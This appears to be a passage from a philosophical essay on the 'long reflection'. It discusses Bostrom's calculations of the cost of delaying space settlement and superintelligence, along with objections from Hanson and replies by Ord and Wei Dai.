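Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay in settling them wastes only a small part of what they could support. Bostrom calculates that a utilitarian who counts all potential lives should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. At that rate, 10,000 years of reflection would be worth the delay if it reduced the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. Since Bostrom counts any permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe, the risk includes settling the galaxy according to badly mistaken values.

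These figures count the small loss of resources during reflection but leave out any danger from the waiting itself. Suppose humanity faces a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year it stays on Earth, and would escape this risk by spreading out. Over 10,000 years the risk adds up to about 1 per cent, which is a thousand times the loss from unused resources. The case for a very long reflection therefore depends much more on how safe humanity is while it reflects than on how many stars go unused.

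The cost also depends on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only people who already exist and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 to 1,400 years, launching it immediately would give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless the risk of it killing everyone was above about 97 per cent.

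His paper then allows people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. A simple version of this model gives a precise stopping rule. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $P$ the present risk that a launch would kill everyone. If safety work reduces $P$ at a steady proportional rate $\lambda$, existing people maximize their expected years of life by launching as soon as

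$$P \le \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \lambda}$$

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, so that the risk falls by about a tenth each year, they should wait a little over nine years. If $\lambda$ is 1, they should wait about three years, because the risk soon becomes small. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, they should launch immediately, because too many of them would die before the wait made much difference. Bostrom also finds that the best delays are longest at intermediate rates of progress. Moral reflection may likewise be too slow to justify the wait, even when people still have a lot to learn.

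A 10,000-year reflection would be terrible for existing people unless they first learned to extend their lives, and Stocker notes that whether to extend them is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to consider. The later paper deliberately leaves out future generations, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one. But humanity can't work out how bad a delay would be without deciding how much possible future people matter, which is also one of the questions it would be reflecting on.

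The agent can at least calculate the loss on each view, as the director did with her two principles. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, existing people should want to wait nine years, and someone who also counts future generations should want to wait longer. Both views therefore support waiting for the first nine years. They would disagree about whether to keep waiting over the following centuries, and further calculation would not settle that.

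### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the proposal in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that irreversible change is normal, because people's many small, correlated choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks this coordination could fairly be called "world government".

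Hanson also worries about how the reflection would end. People would grow up in a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if fifty groups all had to agree, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the vote would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time. They could vote again, but by then more of them might prefer the status quo.

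One participant in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replied that the disagreement is really about values, because Hanson doesn't particularly want the future to go well by present human standards. That may explain why he sees little benefit in the proposal, but it doesn't answer his argument, because someone who cares deeply about present human values has at least as much reason to fear a reflection that never ends.

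Ord's description answers part of the objection. He proposes only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he warns that a single world government could lock in bad values. But such light rules wouldn't stop the gradual changes that Hanson describes, so the reflection could end without anybody deciding to end it. Stricter rules would prevent those changes but might make the reflection permanent. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time before especially important actions. This is close to the rule about irreversible acts and much easier to defend than a general halt.

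Existential security may require irreversible decisions. Stocker suggests that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government, which is the kind of choice the reflection is meant to examine first. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that if reducing risk always means giving up some options, humanity can't neatly complete one stage before beginning the other.

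A long halt might also make people worse at reflecting. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war, commerce and engineering reward people for understanding the world, and that without such pressures the ideas that spread would be those that are enjoyable to believe or useful for punishing dissenters. Without growth, people would compete for a fixed amount of wealth and use moral arguments against one another. Its evidence is mostly loose comparisons, such as the claim that universities are more prone to fashionable errors than businesses, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be. But it identifies a factor that calculations of the losses from delay leave out, which is how the way people live affects the quality of their reflection. It recommends that humanity reflect while it continues to grow and settle space. That avoids the losses from delay but gives up the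 protection a halt would provide against irreversible mistakes.

Wei Dai offers an alternative in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He thinks the main problem is that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, overestimate their competence, and are easy to manipulate, so extra time alone won't be enough. He puts his hope in humanity's slow and rather mysterious progress so far, and wants to prevent anyone from gaining the power to derail it permanently.

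Ord replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He too wants to continue the messy process of improvement through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and he is wary of formalising it because a formal process could get stuck. This moves his proposal further from the static world that Hanson attacks. Dai still sees a difference in the order of events. He doubts that humanity can be secure before it has corrected most of its flaws, since it might take a wrong path early or end the process too soon out of collective overconfidence. Hanson fears the opposite, but Dai's worry is plausible given how quickly Holyoak and Simon's students became confident.

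In the same discussion, a commenter in 2026 suggested that society move forward a little at a time and see what happens, starting with changes that almost nobody considers unethical, such as ending poverty. A bounded civilisation could attempt this without forecasting where 10,000 years of philosophy would lead. However, Hanson's point about small choices applies here too. Each step might be easy to reverse on its own even if a hundred together were not, so people would have to estimate how hard it would be to undo all of them.
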